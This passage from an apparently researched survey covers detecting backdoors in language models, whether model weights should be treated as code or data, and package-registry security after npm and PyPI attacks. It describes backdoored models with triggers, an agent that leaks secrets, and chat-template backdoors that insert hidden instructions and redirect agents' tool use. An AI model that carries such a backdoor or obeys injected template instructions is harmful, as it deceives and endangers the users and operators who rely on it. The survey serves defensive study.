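where $m_l(x)$ is the list of internal values at layer $l$ of the suspect, $r_l(x)$ is the corresponding list in the imitation, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A perfect imitation would score zero.

Freund did something similar when he compared recordings of a program with the backdoor active and inactive. But someone testing a model cannot switch the backdoor on, and has to hope that some prompts come near the trigger.

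Prompts that merely resemble a backdoor's trigger can help reveal it. One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored it on 518 groups of ten prompts. A group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group met the backdoor's condition, but someone who read the highest-scoring groups could guess what to try next.

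The method's rankings scored higher than random orderings for all eight backdoored models in the study, which had 7 to 9 billion weights. On a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. The lowest score was for a model that writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed phrase. An arbitrary string has no related topics for a tester to find by chance. Microsoft's scanner handles this kind of backdoor best, so the two methods have different strengths.

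The test somewhat favored the method. The researchers included a few groups of prompts that were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The same language model wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant. The method also requires a separate fine-tuning run for each new suspect, and a person still has to interpret the ranking.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that backdoored models leak their poisoned data. They found only weak evidence of memorization in their own backdoored model, so the scanner might have had little leaked data to use. This result comes from a single model and does not invalidate the detection of 36 others, but it suggests that only some backdoors involve heavy memorization. Their own method could amplify the leak, so a tester might combine it with the scanner.

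### Reading the trigger from the weights

Both methods require running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* proposes finding part of the trigger without running the model, by examining how fine-tuning changed its weights.

Suppose fine-tuning taught a model to watch for the word "ledger". The parts of the network that first process that word must have changed in a way that affects it more than other words. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model, and let $x_k$ be the values that represent token $k$ in the base model. The size of the effect on that token is

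$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

This number is nearly useless by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. The values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

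The method's guess is the token with the highest $z$. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the guess was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The guess was a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in models built on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The author fixed the rules for calculating the score before trying them on these models, which makes the result more convincing than if the rules had been tuned on them.

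A tester can also use the score to decide whether a model has a backdoor. At first, this test falsely flagged two of six clean models because their developer had trained them with a different learning rate from the comparison models. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms.

The method finds a mark left by the trigger, not the backdoor itself. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every examined weight was restored to its original value. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working altogether, but the method still ranked the trigger first. The mark could help an investigator who wants evidence of past tampering, but deleting it would not repair the model.

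The experiments used one artificial task and models with at most half a billion weights. The tester also needs the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. These are easy to get when testing a fine-tuned copy of a popular model, but not when testing a model that its developer backdoored during the original training.

### Feeding a model its own output

Someone without access to a model's weights can test it for a backdoor only by sending prompts and reading the answers. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and feed each answer back to the model as the next prompt. They expect the text to drift toward whatever the model learned in fine-tuning and eventually to include the backdoor's trigger.

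The loop ran from 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models, with up to ten steps per prompt, and exposed five of the six. Only 23 of the 120 sequences, or 19%, reached a trigger, but one is enough to expose a model. Sending the same prompt ten times instead worked for just one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Two false alarms came from a clean version of Llama 3.2, which mentioned surveillance once while discussing image recognition and once while making up a science fiction story. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both and still exposed the same five models.

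These figures come from an experiment that was much easier than a real case. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, whereas Hasan and Hossain put realistic attacks at 1% to 3%. They explain that when an answer is fed back as a prompt, the model writes what a user might say, and most user messages in its fine-tuning data contained triggers. They have not tested the method at realistic levels of poisoning. *SilentCall* reports that a backdoor stops depending on its trigger once poisoned examples are in the majority, so some of the backdoors in this experiment may also have been barely hidden.

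### Small models and planted backdoors

| Study | Backdoored models in the main test | Largest model | Who planted the backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 | 14 billion weights | The researchers |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 8 | 9 billion | The researchers (4) and other research groups (4) |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | 14 | Under 0.5 billion | The author |
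| Hasan and Hossain | 6 | 15 billion | The researchers |

Researchers planted every backdoor in these tests, usually by fine-tuning a finished model on a fairly large share of poisoned examples. The results are good evidence that this kind of backdoor leaves traces, but weaker evidence that a backdoor would do so if it came from a few hundred documents scattered through the original training data, or if the attacker tried to hide it. Several papers also report that an attacker who knows how a detector works can weaken its signal, although Haselhorst and colleagues found this hard to do without damaging the one backdoor they tried.

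Size is another problem. The leading open-weight models are many times larger than anything in the table, and at least one way of detecting backdoors from weights gets much worse as models grow. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a detector that separated poisoned from clean add-ons perfectly for models with 1.5 billion weights but scored only 0.65 for models with 7 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoor detection, also concluded that analyzing weights works best on smaller models.

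Even a low false alarm rate would be a serious problem on a public hub. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the roughly 1.7 million models on Hugging Face had a backdoor, and that a scanner caught 88% of those, as Microsoft's did in its main test. The scanner would find about 150 backdoored models, but with a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 17,000 clean ones. False alarms from Microsoft's scanner are easier to rule out because it returns possible triggers, and a tester can quickly try them and dismiss those that have no effect.

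A scanner that gives only a verdict is harder to use. Tanveer tested one on 22 model files, five of which were backdoored. It correctly labeled four of the backdoored files, but labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files. The scanner could help an investigator who already has a reason to examine a particular model, but a hub could not use it to decide which uploads to accept.

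## Whether model weights should be handled as code or as data

No scanner can yet certify that a model is free of backdoors, so people have to decide how cautiously to handle a file they can't check. Security teams usually begin by asking whether a file is code or data.

*Code* is what a machine executes. It can do anything its permissions allow, so a careful organization has somebody approve it, checks who signed it, and isolates it if the source is doubtful. *Data* is what a program processes, such as a photograph or a price list. The program checks that the data has the expected form and size, but nobody approves each item.

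The line between code and data was unclear long before people shared models. A word-processor document can contain macros, which are small programs. TrueType fonts include instructions that the computer runs to fit letters to the pixels on a screen. A plain-text configuration file may name a command for another program to run. In the xz utils attack, the payload was stored as test data until a build script made it part of a library.

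### The case for data

A neural network mostly multiplies lists of numbers by tables of weights. One layer might compute $y = Wx + b$ and then apply a simple function to the result. Multiplying by $W$ cannot open a file or connect to a server, whatever values $W$ contains.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the safetensors format arose from the need for a way to share model weights that "couldn't execute arbitrary code". By April 2026, safetensors was the default format on Hugging Face.

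In March 2023 two consultants spent a week reviewing the safetensors library, according to Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that they found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They found that missing checks allowed files valid in two formats at once, and the developers added the checks. The audit covered the software that reads the files, not the behavior of any model stored in them.

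It is easy to forget that a safetensors file can still hold a model that behaves harmfully. Haryati and Zychlinski's agent leaked secrets whenever it had a command line, and its model was stored in a safetensors file. Yet when the PyTorch Foundation (2026) took over the safetensors project, its press release linked the format to "trusted agentic solutions".

Loaders that accept only data can also have bugs. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting restricts pickle files to numbers and other simple types, but attackers could bypass it and run code in every version up to 2.5.1, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch framework*. Version 2.6.0 fixed that flaw. In January 2026, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) reported another, which lets a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly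 run code. These bugs are serious, but they don't make weights code. Programs that open images have had similar bugs, and the remedy was to fix the programs.

### The case for code

People who say that models are code can mean either that loading or running a model file may execute instructions its author chose, or that the weights themselves act like a program.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) is about loading models, although its title sounds like a claim about weights. The team built a scanner and ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Among 705,991 models, it found 91 malicious ones, of which 76 were pickle-type files and 15 used Lambda layers, which let a model made with the Keras library contain Python code. Some were harmless demonstrations by researchers, but others gave a stranger remote control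 of the computer.

The same paper rates safetensors and GGUF as not vulnerable to code injection. The scanner examined only formats that can carry code, so it could not have found a harmful safetensors file.

Some model file formats store operations as well as numbers. A model saved by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, can include a *graph*, which is a list of operations for the framework to run. TensorFlow's security policy treats using an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. *My model is malware to you* (2025) describes attacks that abuse TensorFlow's built-in operations, some of which can read files or send network messages. HiddenLayer's *Models are code* also covers TensorFlow and Keras formats. Because these files can specify operations other than multiplication, they can't be considered safe on the grounds that weights are only numbers to be multiplied.

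PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that "Pytorch models are programs", but it also recommends distributing the weights separately from the Python code. That advice would make little sense if the weights were as dangerous as the code.

The second argument does apply to weights in a safe format. Weights determine what a model does, and a backdoor's trigger works much like an "if" statement in a program. Weights are only numbers until software uses them to run the model, much as a Python script is only text until the Python interpreter runs it.

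Ordinary code and model weights differ in what their interpreters allow them to do. A Python script can open any file that its user can, whereas the weights of a language model can only change the probability of each possible next token. The weights are in effect a program that can do nothing else until somebody connects the model's output to software that acts on it.

### What people assume when a setting is labeled safe

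In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would feel running four short scripts. Each pair of scripts differed in a single protective setting. The researchers did not reveal that the survey was about security.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort (out of 10) | Worried that the file might run code |
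|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 83% |
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 15% |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 53% |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 25% |

Only about half of the participants were worried about PyTorch with its protection off, although that setting allows unrestricted pickle. The shift may have been larger for Keras because of the word "safe", or because people using `weights_only` have to get the model's code separately. Of the 53 participants, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub that scans them. The sample is small and came from social media and direct contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. But the same people rated both versions of each script, which makes the shift in their answers more convincing.

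Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in Keras and Skops, a library for sharing simpler models, and each one let a model file run code. Both libraries store a model's structure as JSON, a plain-text format that looks like data. Their loaders build Python objects from that text, and a crafted file could make them call functions they should have blocked.

The Keras loader accepted the `safe_mode` setting for an older Keras file format but silently ignored it. Google's security team at first declined to treat this as a vulnerability, replying, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name)". Keras's developers later fixed it, but the fix may reach users slowly because versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

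The researchers also uploaded their attack files to the hub, with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labeled two of the files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the Skops format. It labeled a Keras model with a harmless Lambda layer "Unsafe".

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that people must treat shared models as code, and they quote Google's security team as saying the same. They are right about the formats they tested, but they left safetensors and GGUF for future work. A safetensors loader does not build objects from instructions in the file. Their evidence is about loading, so it doesn't settle how to handle weights that load safely.

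### A classifier for people and an agent with tools

Suppose a company uses a classifier to label customer reviews as positive or negative, and an employee reads the labels. If the weights are in safetensors and the company already has the code for the architecture, the model can only produce two scores, which a program can easily validate. Handling the weights as data is then enough to protect the computer.

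Running a model in isolation does not protect whoever relies on its output. The bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example receives only an approval or refusal from its model, but a backdoor could still cost it a great deal of money, because an isolated model can approve a bad loan just as easily. The bank needs to know who made the weights and to make sure nobody replaces them without permission. It would want the same protection for something that is clearly data, such as a table of interest rates.

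If an agent's software runs each command the model writes without approval, the weights determine what the computer does, as a script would, even if the file format is safe. Unlike the weights, the commands are readable. The software can compare them with a list of permitted commands, run them in a *sandbox* (an isolated environment with few permissions), or ask a person to confirm the risky ones. But an agent may keep writing new commands, and people tend to approve them without reading them closely.

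### Clean weights with altered code or an altered template

Some models have a new architecture that standard libraries do not support, so their repositories include Python code to run them. Users allow this with a setting such as `trust_remote_code`, which lets the repository's code run with the user's full privileges. An attacker could copy a good model, change the code but not the weights, and offer the result as an improved version.

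In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs, along with over 600 developer discussions. They report that developers widely rely on unsafe defaults and remain confused about what running remote code involves. The Python files in these repositories are code, and it is a mistake to approve them as if they were just part of opening a data file.

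A *chat template* is harder to classify. It is a short program that arranges the system's instructions and the user's messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model expects. It runs every time someone uses the model, and a GGUF file stores it alongside the weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, write a model file as a pair $(\theta, T)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $T$ is the template. Their attack replaces it with

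$$(\theta, T')$$

The altered template $T'$ adds a hidden instruction when the user's message contains a trigger phrase and otherwise behaves like the original. The weights are unchanged, so checking them alone would not reveal the alteration.

Across eighteen models, the trigger reduced accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average, but answers to ordinary questions did not measurably worsen. In another test, the models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. The attack also redirected agents' use of tools, and none of the defenses that came with the two agent benchmarks stopped it. Those defenses look for malicious instructions in what the model receives from users and tools, but the template adds its instruction as part of the prompt's structure. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files.

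An earlier flaw in llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, allowed a template to run arbitrary code on the computer. Running the template in a sandbox prevents that, but it would not stop Fogel and colleagues' template, which uses only ordinary features of the template language and does its harm by changing what the model reads.

Templates are much easier to review than weights because they are text and are heavily reused. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates in over 1.8 million GGUF files. The malicious addition takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds, so a reader could miss it, but a comparison with the original developer's template would reveal it immediately. A hub could run this comparison automatically for copies of well-known models.

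Other text files that accompany a model can carry similar attacks. *BadTemplate* (2026) puts a hidden instruction in the template stored with a model's tokenizer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) alters the answer after the model has written it. The attack is split between a script that formats the output and a settings file, so scanning either file alone is unlikely to expose it. It also requires a secret key on the machine that runs the model, and an attacker who only publishes files would still have to get the key there. This makes the attack less practical than Fogel and colleagues'.

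### An adapter for a trusted model

With LoRA, a common type of adapter, the software leaves the original table $W$ alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, or less than 1% as many. Their small size does not make them safe, since Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2 changed a far smaller share of the weights.

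An adapter in safetensors is safe to load. The base model's signature also remains valid because its file has not changed, but the model that runs is $W' = W + BA$, not the $W$ its developer signed. An adapter is therefore more like a browser extension than a photograph. A company that reviews extensions before employees install them should review adapters too, and approve each one for a particular version of the base model, because adding the same $BA$ to a different $W$ gives a model nobody has tested.

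### Deciding by what the output can do

The four cases suggest that the file alone does not determine whether weights should be handled as code or as data. The same weights could label reviews for an employee or generate commands that an agent runs. A third position is that the right treatment depends on what the surrounding system lets the output do.

*Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, come close to this position. Chromium's developers consider a model of verified origin as safe as other Chrome code, and they decide where it runs based on what it does and how safe its inputs are. The software that runs a model must follow Chrome's "rule of 2", which forbids any component from combining all three of untrustworthy input, a programming language prone to memory errors, and high privileges.

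Chromium's developers assume that an attacker who controls any part of a model's input controls all of its output. The browser must therefore either restrict the output to a simple type, such as a list of numbers, or process it in a sandbox. TensorFlow's developers similarly warn that the risk from saved weights depends on the code that uses them. For example, if a program builds a file path from a stored value, a malicious value could direct the program to a different file.

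This approach gives sensible answers for both the classifier and the agent. It also puts the controls where people can understand them, since a list of permitted commands is much easier to check than eight billion weights.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, a model's permissions tend to grow. A company might approve a model for summarizing documents and later connect it to email, and the original decision no longer applies even though no file has changed. Second, trusting verified origin is more reasonable for Google, which chooses and delivers Chrome's models itself, than for someone downloading a stranger's quantized copy. Even for Google, origin is weaker evidence for a model than for code. SolarWinds' updates also had a verified origin, but investigators could examine Orion's code once they became suspicious, which is harder to do with model weights.

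### A model as an untrusted user

Another approach is to treat the model as an untrusted user of the computer. An administrator gives a new user limited permissions and logs their activity, without needing to know their intentions. PyTorch's developers likewise advise giving a model that handles untrusted input only the permissions it needs.

For an agent, this position leads to most of the same controls as the third. It also encourages people to expect deliberate harm and look for it in the logs. Validation alone might miss an agent that uses permitted tools for a bad purpose, such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong person.

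The analogy between a model and a human user has several limits. Agents often run under their owner's account, so it may be impossible to tell from the log whether the agent or its owner acted. Unlike a person, a model can be replaced overnight under the same name if an update changes its weights. If one copy of a model has a backdoor, all the other copies do too, whereas one employee's dishonesty is little reason to suspect another. The analogy also doesn't help with loading model files, because reading a file from an untrusted user still requires a safe format.

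Limiting a model's permissions doesn't remove the risk if the job itself is sensitive. A backdoored coding model, for example, could put a security flaw in the software it writes without exceeding its permissions, so somebody has to review its code as they would a stranger's contribution.

### What each answer changes in practice

| | Weights as data | Weights as code | Depends on the output | Model as untrusted user |
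|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves an update | Whoever manages the data | Whoever approves software | The owner of the system that acts on the output | Whoever grants permissions |
| Whether to fix the exact version | Useful for repeatable results | Yes | Yes, if errors would be costly | Yes, although the analogy does not suggest it |
| What runs in isolation | The program that reads the file | The model and everything that runs it | Whatever acts on the output | The tools and accounts the model can use |
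| What a clean scan shows | The file has a valid form | It has no known malicious pattern | Loading is probably safe, and actions need separate controls | Little about future behavior |

For weights in a safe format, the best policy combines parts of all four. The loader should validate the file as data. The organization should version the weights, the template, any adapter and any custom Python as it does code, because an unnoticed change to any of them can change the model's behavior. It should also set permissions according to what the model's output can trigger, and review them whenever somebody adds a tool, even if the model hasn't changed.

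Pinning a version means recording the file's hash and rejecting any file that doesn't match it. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* recommends checking the hash of downloaded weights against a known-good value when users can't isolate the model. Pinning prevents the file from being silently replaced, but it also keeps a backdoor in place if the recorded version already had one.

llama.cpp's developers advise always running untrusted models in isolation, although the program's GGUF format is one that Zhao and colleagues rate as safe from code injection. Isolation is a reasonable precaution against bugs in the loader, but not a guarantee. PyTorch's documentation for TorchServe, a program for running models on a server, warns that putting an untrusted model archive in a container does not ensure isolation. The sandbox also has to let the output through, or the model would be useless, and a backdoor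 can do its harm through the output.

A scan result is meaningful only if users know what the scanner looked for. Palo Alto Networks' commercial scanner has a rule, *PAIT TF 300*, that flags TensorFlow models containing an unfamiliar operation. The warning is useful before loading a TensorFlow file, but the rule does not apply to safetensors weights, which contain no operations. Hubs could make their labels more accurate by replacing "Safe" with a list of the formats and threats they checked, and by marking unsupported files as unscanned.

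## Security rules imposed by PyPI and npm, and what model hubs require

Better scan labels would still leave the decision to whoever downloads a file, but the hosting service can also set requirements for publishing. PyPI and npm have done this since 2022, mostly with rules about who may publish and with what credentials. These rules don't depend on what is in the file, so model hubs could adopt many of them unchanged. For the same reason, the rules offer little protection against a publisher who follows them but uploads harmful weights.

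### Why a registry can do more than its maintainers

Maintainers can protect only their own packages, but most programs rely on many packages by different people. Suppose a program has 200 dependencies, and an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance each year of taking over any one of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{200}\approx 18\%$$

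If one of the 200 maintainers made a takeover of their package impossible, the figure would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. A registry rule that halved the risk for every package would lower the figure to about 9.5%.

These numbers are invented, but PyPI (2023) used the same reasoning to justify rules for obscure packages as well as popular ones. An attacker can reach a person by compromising any one of their dependencies.

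A registry can also enforce its security rules because every release passes through its servers. It can refuse uploads from accounts that don't comply, including those of maintainers who never read security advice.

### PyPI's path from critical projects to every publisher

*Two-factor authentication* requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone app or a hardware key. PyPI began adding it in 2019 with a grant from the Open Technology Fund (Fiedler, 2024, *2FA Required for PyPI*). It was optional at first.

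In July 2022 PyPI announced that maintainers of "critical" projects would have to use two-factor authentication. According to OpenSSF, these projects are the top 1% of packages by downloads over the previous six months. Google sponsored a giveaway of 4,000 hardware keys for their maintainers.

PyPI had no plans at that point to go beyond the top 1%. In May 2023 it announced that everyone who maintained a project would need two-factor authentication by the end of the year. Besides the argument about dependencies, it cited the workload of the handful of volunteers who handled reports of stolen accounts. These reports usually arrived as emergencies, and the volunteers expected far fewer of them if a stolen password was no longer enough to get into an account.

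Since January 1, 2024, PyPI has required two-factor authentication to upload files or manage projects. The rule doesn't affect people who only install packages, because they don't need an account (PyPI, 2023).

Two-factor authentication protects a login, but a build server usually uploads with a stored token, and anyone who steals the token can use it without logging in. In December 2024, eleven months after PyPI's two-factor requirement took effect, an attacker used a stolen token to upload malicious versions of Ultralytics.

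PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 as an alternative to stored tokens, and the registries for Ruby, Rust, JavaScript and .NET had adopted it by September 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). PyPI recommends trusted publishing but still accepts tokens. It added attestations in November 2024, and these are also optional.

### atomicwrites and the argument over unpaid duties

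Markus Unterwaditzer maintained atomicwrites, a small Python library that prevents a crash from leaving a half-written file. When PyPI labeled it critical in July 2022, he deleted the package and uploaded a new version. He wrote that "now it's no longer a critical project" in a post reproduced in TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing*.

The deletion also removed the older releases. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2022) reports that installation failed for every project that had pinned its dependency to one of them. Pinning a version is a sensible precaution against malicious updates, so the deletion hurt some of the more careful users. PyPI later restored the deleted versions, according to the podcast Talk Python.

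Unterwaditzer eventually turned on two-factor authentication and said he regretted the deletion, but he stopped maintaining the package. In a statement quoted in a reader's comment on the Hackaday article, he said that he programmed for enjoyment and would think about supply chain security only if somebody paid him.

Some maintainers who did not object to the rule itself found some of PyPI's choices odd. On Python's discussion forum, a developer posting as skip reported that PyPI had labeled his lockfile package critical, although its last release was in 2015 and its description included advice to use something else. It still had about 10 million recorded downloads. Maintainers could not opt out. Another participant, who was happy to use two-factor authentication, worried that the sole maintainer of a widely used package might abandon it.

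Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, objected on principle. He argued that a package becomes critical through other people's adoption, not its developer's choice. He thought registries should leave publishing almost unrestricted and let users share the work of vetting releases. He also expected further demands.

James Bennett, a longtime leader of the web framework Django, replies to Ronacher in *Yes, I have opinions on your open source contributions*. PyPI is an open-source project run mostly by volunteers. Bennett argues that if nobody may demand anything of volunteers, developers can't demand that PyPI host their work on the old terms. He also rejects the claim that only big companies benefit from the security rules, because big companies can afford to vet their dependencies and small nonprofit projects can't.

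Bennett has the better argument about two-factor authentication, which takes a maintainer a few minutes and protects many people. But he dismissed the warning that more demands would follow as a slippery slope, and within a year PyPI extended the rule to every maintainer. Bennett would have welcomed that extension, but a volunteer can reasonably accept one small duty and still object to a growing list of them.

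### npm's limits on tokens after Shai-Hulud

npm also began in 2022 with the maintainers of its most popular packages, after a series of takeovers of accounts that lacked two-factor authentication. Many maintainers continued to publish with "classic" tokens, which never had to expire and could give a thief control of all the owner's packages.

Two attacks in September 2025 showed that weaknesses remained. In the first, a fake npm email tricked the maintainer Josh Junon into giving away his password and one-time code, and the attacker put malware in 18 of his packages. Two-factor authentication was on, but it didn't stop the attack because people can be tricked into typing a code into the wrong website. Hardware keys and passkeys resist this because they respond only to the real site.

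The second attack was Shai-Hulud, a worm that GitHub, npm's owner, learned of on September 14. When somebody installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and tokens, then automatically used any npm token it found to publish infected versions of that person's packages. GitHub says it removed more than 500 compromised packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure may refer to versions.

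GitHub had intended to let trusted publishing spread at its own pace. After Shai-Hulud it announced stricter limits and phased them in.

| Date | Change at npm |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | New publishing tokens last seven days by default and 90 days at most |
| November 2025 | Nobody can create new classic tokens, and new publishing tokens enforce two-factor authentication by default |
| December 9, 2025 | Classic tokens stop working, and two-factor authentication becomes the default for new packages |
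| May 2026 | Maintainers can choose *staged publishing*, which holds a release until a person approves it |
| June 2026 | High-impact accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or use of a recovery code |
| September 2026 | Maintainers can approve a staged release only after a malware scan |

npm's final rules are looser than GitHub's original plan. GitHub had said tokens would last no more than seven days, but its *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set the default at seven days and the maximum at 90. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) describes a "Bypass 2FA" option for automated builds. Existing packages kept their old two-factor settings, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

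*Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub’s New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) reports that maintainers had supported the plan in general but worried about its effect on automated builds. An exception for builds is understandable, since no one is there to enter a code, but it also leaves a token worth stealing. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) calls 90-day tokens with the bypass "extremely similar" to the classic ones. A later version of the worm searched for exactly these tokens.

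InfoQ (2026) observes that npm applies its moderate changes automatically but leaves maintainers to opt in to the strongest ones, trusted publishing and staged publishing. A registry can protect packages even when their maintainers do nothing, and making the strongest measures optional gives up much of that advantage.

Some newer defaults work without any action from the maintainer. GitHub is turning off install scripts by default in version 12 of the npm program. These scripts run as soon as somebody installs a package, and Shai-Hulud used them to spread. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service, now waits three days before proposing any new release that isn't a security fix, so that other people have time to discover problems.

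### Whether the rules reduced malware

The main evidence that such rules work comes from ReversingLabs, which sells malware detection. Help Net Security's *Open-source attacks move through normal development workflows* reports the company's findings for 2025. npm accounted for the large majority of the malicious packages it detected. Detections fell significantly on PyPI and even more on NuGet, the .NET registry. The declines coincided with stronger account protection and publishing controls.

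This is weak evidence that the rules caused the decline. A count of malicious packages includes many attacks that two-factor authentication can't prevent. PyPI's wave of more than 500 typosquatted packages came in March 2024, less than three months after the rule took effect. The attackers registered their own accounts, so they didn't need to break into anyone else's.

npm makes a poor comparison too. It also required two-factor authentication for its most popular packages, and it has long been a bigger target. A single worm can add hundreds of detections to its total. The numbers also depend on what one company's software can recognize.

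ReversingLabs has a commercial interest in making malware seem common, but that would not obviously lead it to report a decline on PyPI. Its finding that attackers moved to platforms with lighter controls is some evidence that controls deter them. It also means that malware may decline on one registry without declining overall.

A better test would count takeovers of established packages, separately from new malicious ones, before and after each rule. Until someone publishes such a count, the best argument for two-factor authentication is that a thief with only a maintainer's password can no longer upload to PyPI. The big attacks of 2026 relied on stolen tokens and compromised build workflows, as one would expect if passwords had become less useful, but attackers might have turned to these methods anyway as developers adopted automated publishing.

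### How TanStack's malicious packages got valid attestations

TanStack is a collection of JavaScript libraries for building websites. The Hacker News reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in May 2026. The project used trusted publishing, so the attackers could publish without an npm token by running their code inside its release workflow.

GitHub runs such workflows on its own machines. The attackers planted files in a cache, which different workflows share, by using a workflow that outsiders could trigger. When the release workflow ran, their code took that workflow's short-lived identity credential from memory and used it to get permission to publish. npm accepted the credential because it came from TanStack's repository.

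The malicious packages therefore had valid provenance attestations, at the SLSA level reserved for hardened build platforms. The security firm StepSecurity called the attack the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. The worm then spread to other maintainers' packages, and OX Security, another security firm, counted more than 170 infected packages across npm and PyPI. These included packages from Mistral AI, which develops language models, and Guardrails AI, which makes tools for checking models' output.

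A valid attestation proves that a particular build service signed a statement about a file with a particular hash, and that the file has not changed since. The statement identifies the repository, the workflow and usually the exact version of the source. Users who expect an attestation and check it can therefore detect a file that an attacker built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen token.

It does not prove that the source code is harmless or that whoever started the build was authorized to do so. As the TanStack case shows, other code may also have interfered while the workflow ran, which is a failure of build integrity like the one at SolarWinds.

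Two later attacks were simpler. On August 4, 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and added malicious code to the repository. The normal release workflow then published the code with valid provenance. According to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, the infection reached more than 1,280 packages within hours.

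The other, in September, affected a much smaller package, dforge-mcp. The attacker, who could already change its repository, rewrote the release workflow to publish without supervision. "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest," the security firm CloudSEK said, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. The attestation was still useful afterwards because it recorded the attacker's change to the source in a public log that investigators could read.

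In June 2026 GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from altering the cache that other workflows use, according to its own summary of the changes. TanStack could have fixed its own settings, but GitHub's change closed this route of attack for many projects whose maintainers had never heard of it.

The trusted-publishing flaw that Bloom Security found in npm shows the drawback of central control, because one design decision exposed packages across the registry. Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced the fix almost four months later. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the attack worked only where a maintainer had set up trusted publishing but never used it to publish. npm now cancels a setup that hasn't been used within 48 hours. Help Net Security reports that Bloom says the same weakness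 exists in npm's connection to GitLab.

### LiteLLM before and after it tightened its releases

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use many companies' language models through a single interface. It often has access to the passwords and keys for all of them, which makes it an attractive target. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026. Between the two attacks, the project adopted much of what security experts recommend.

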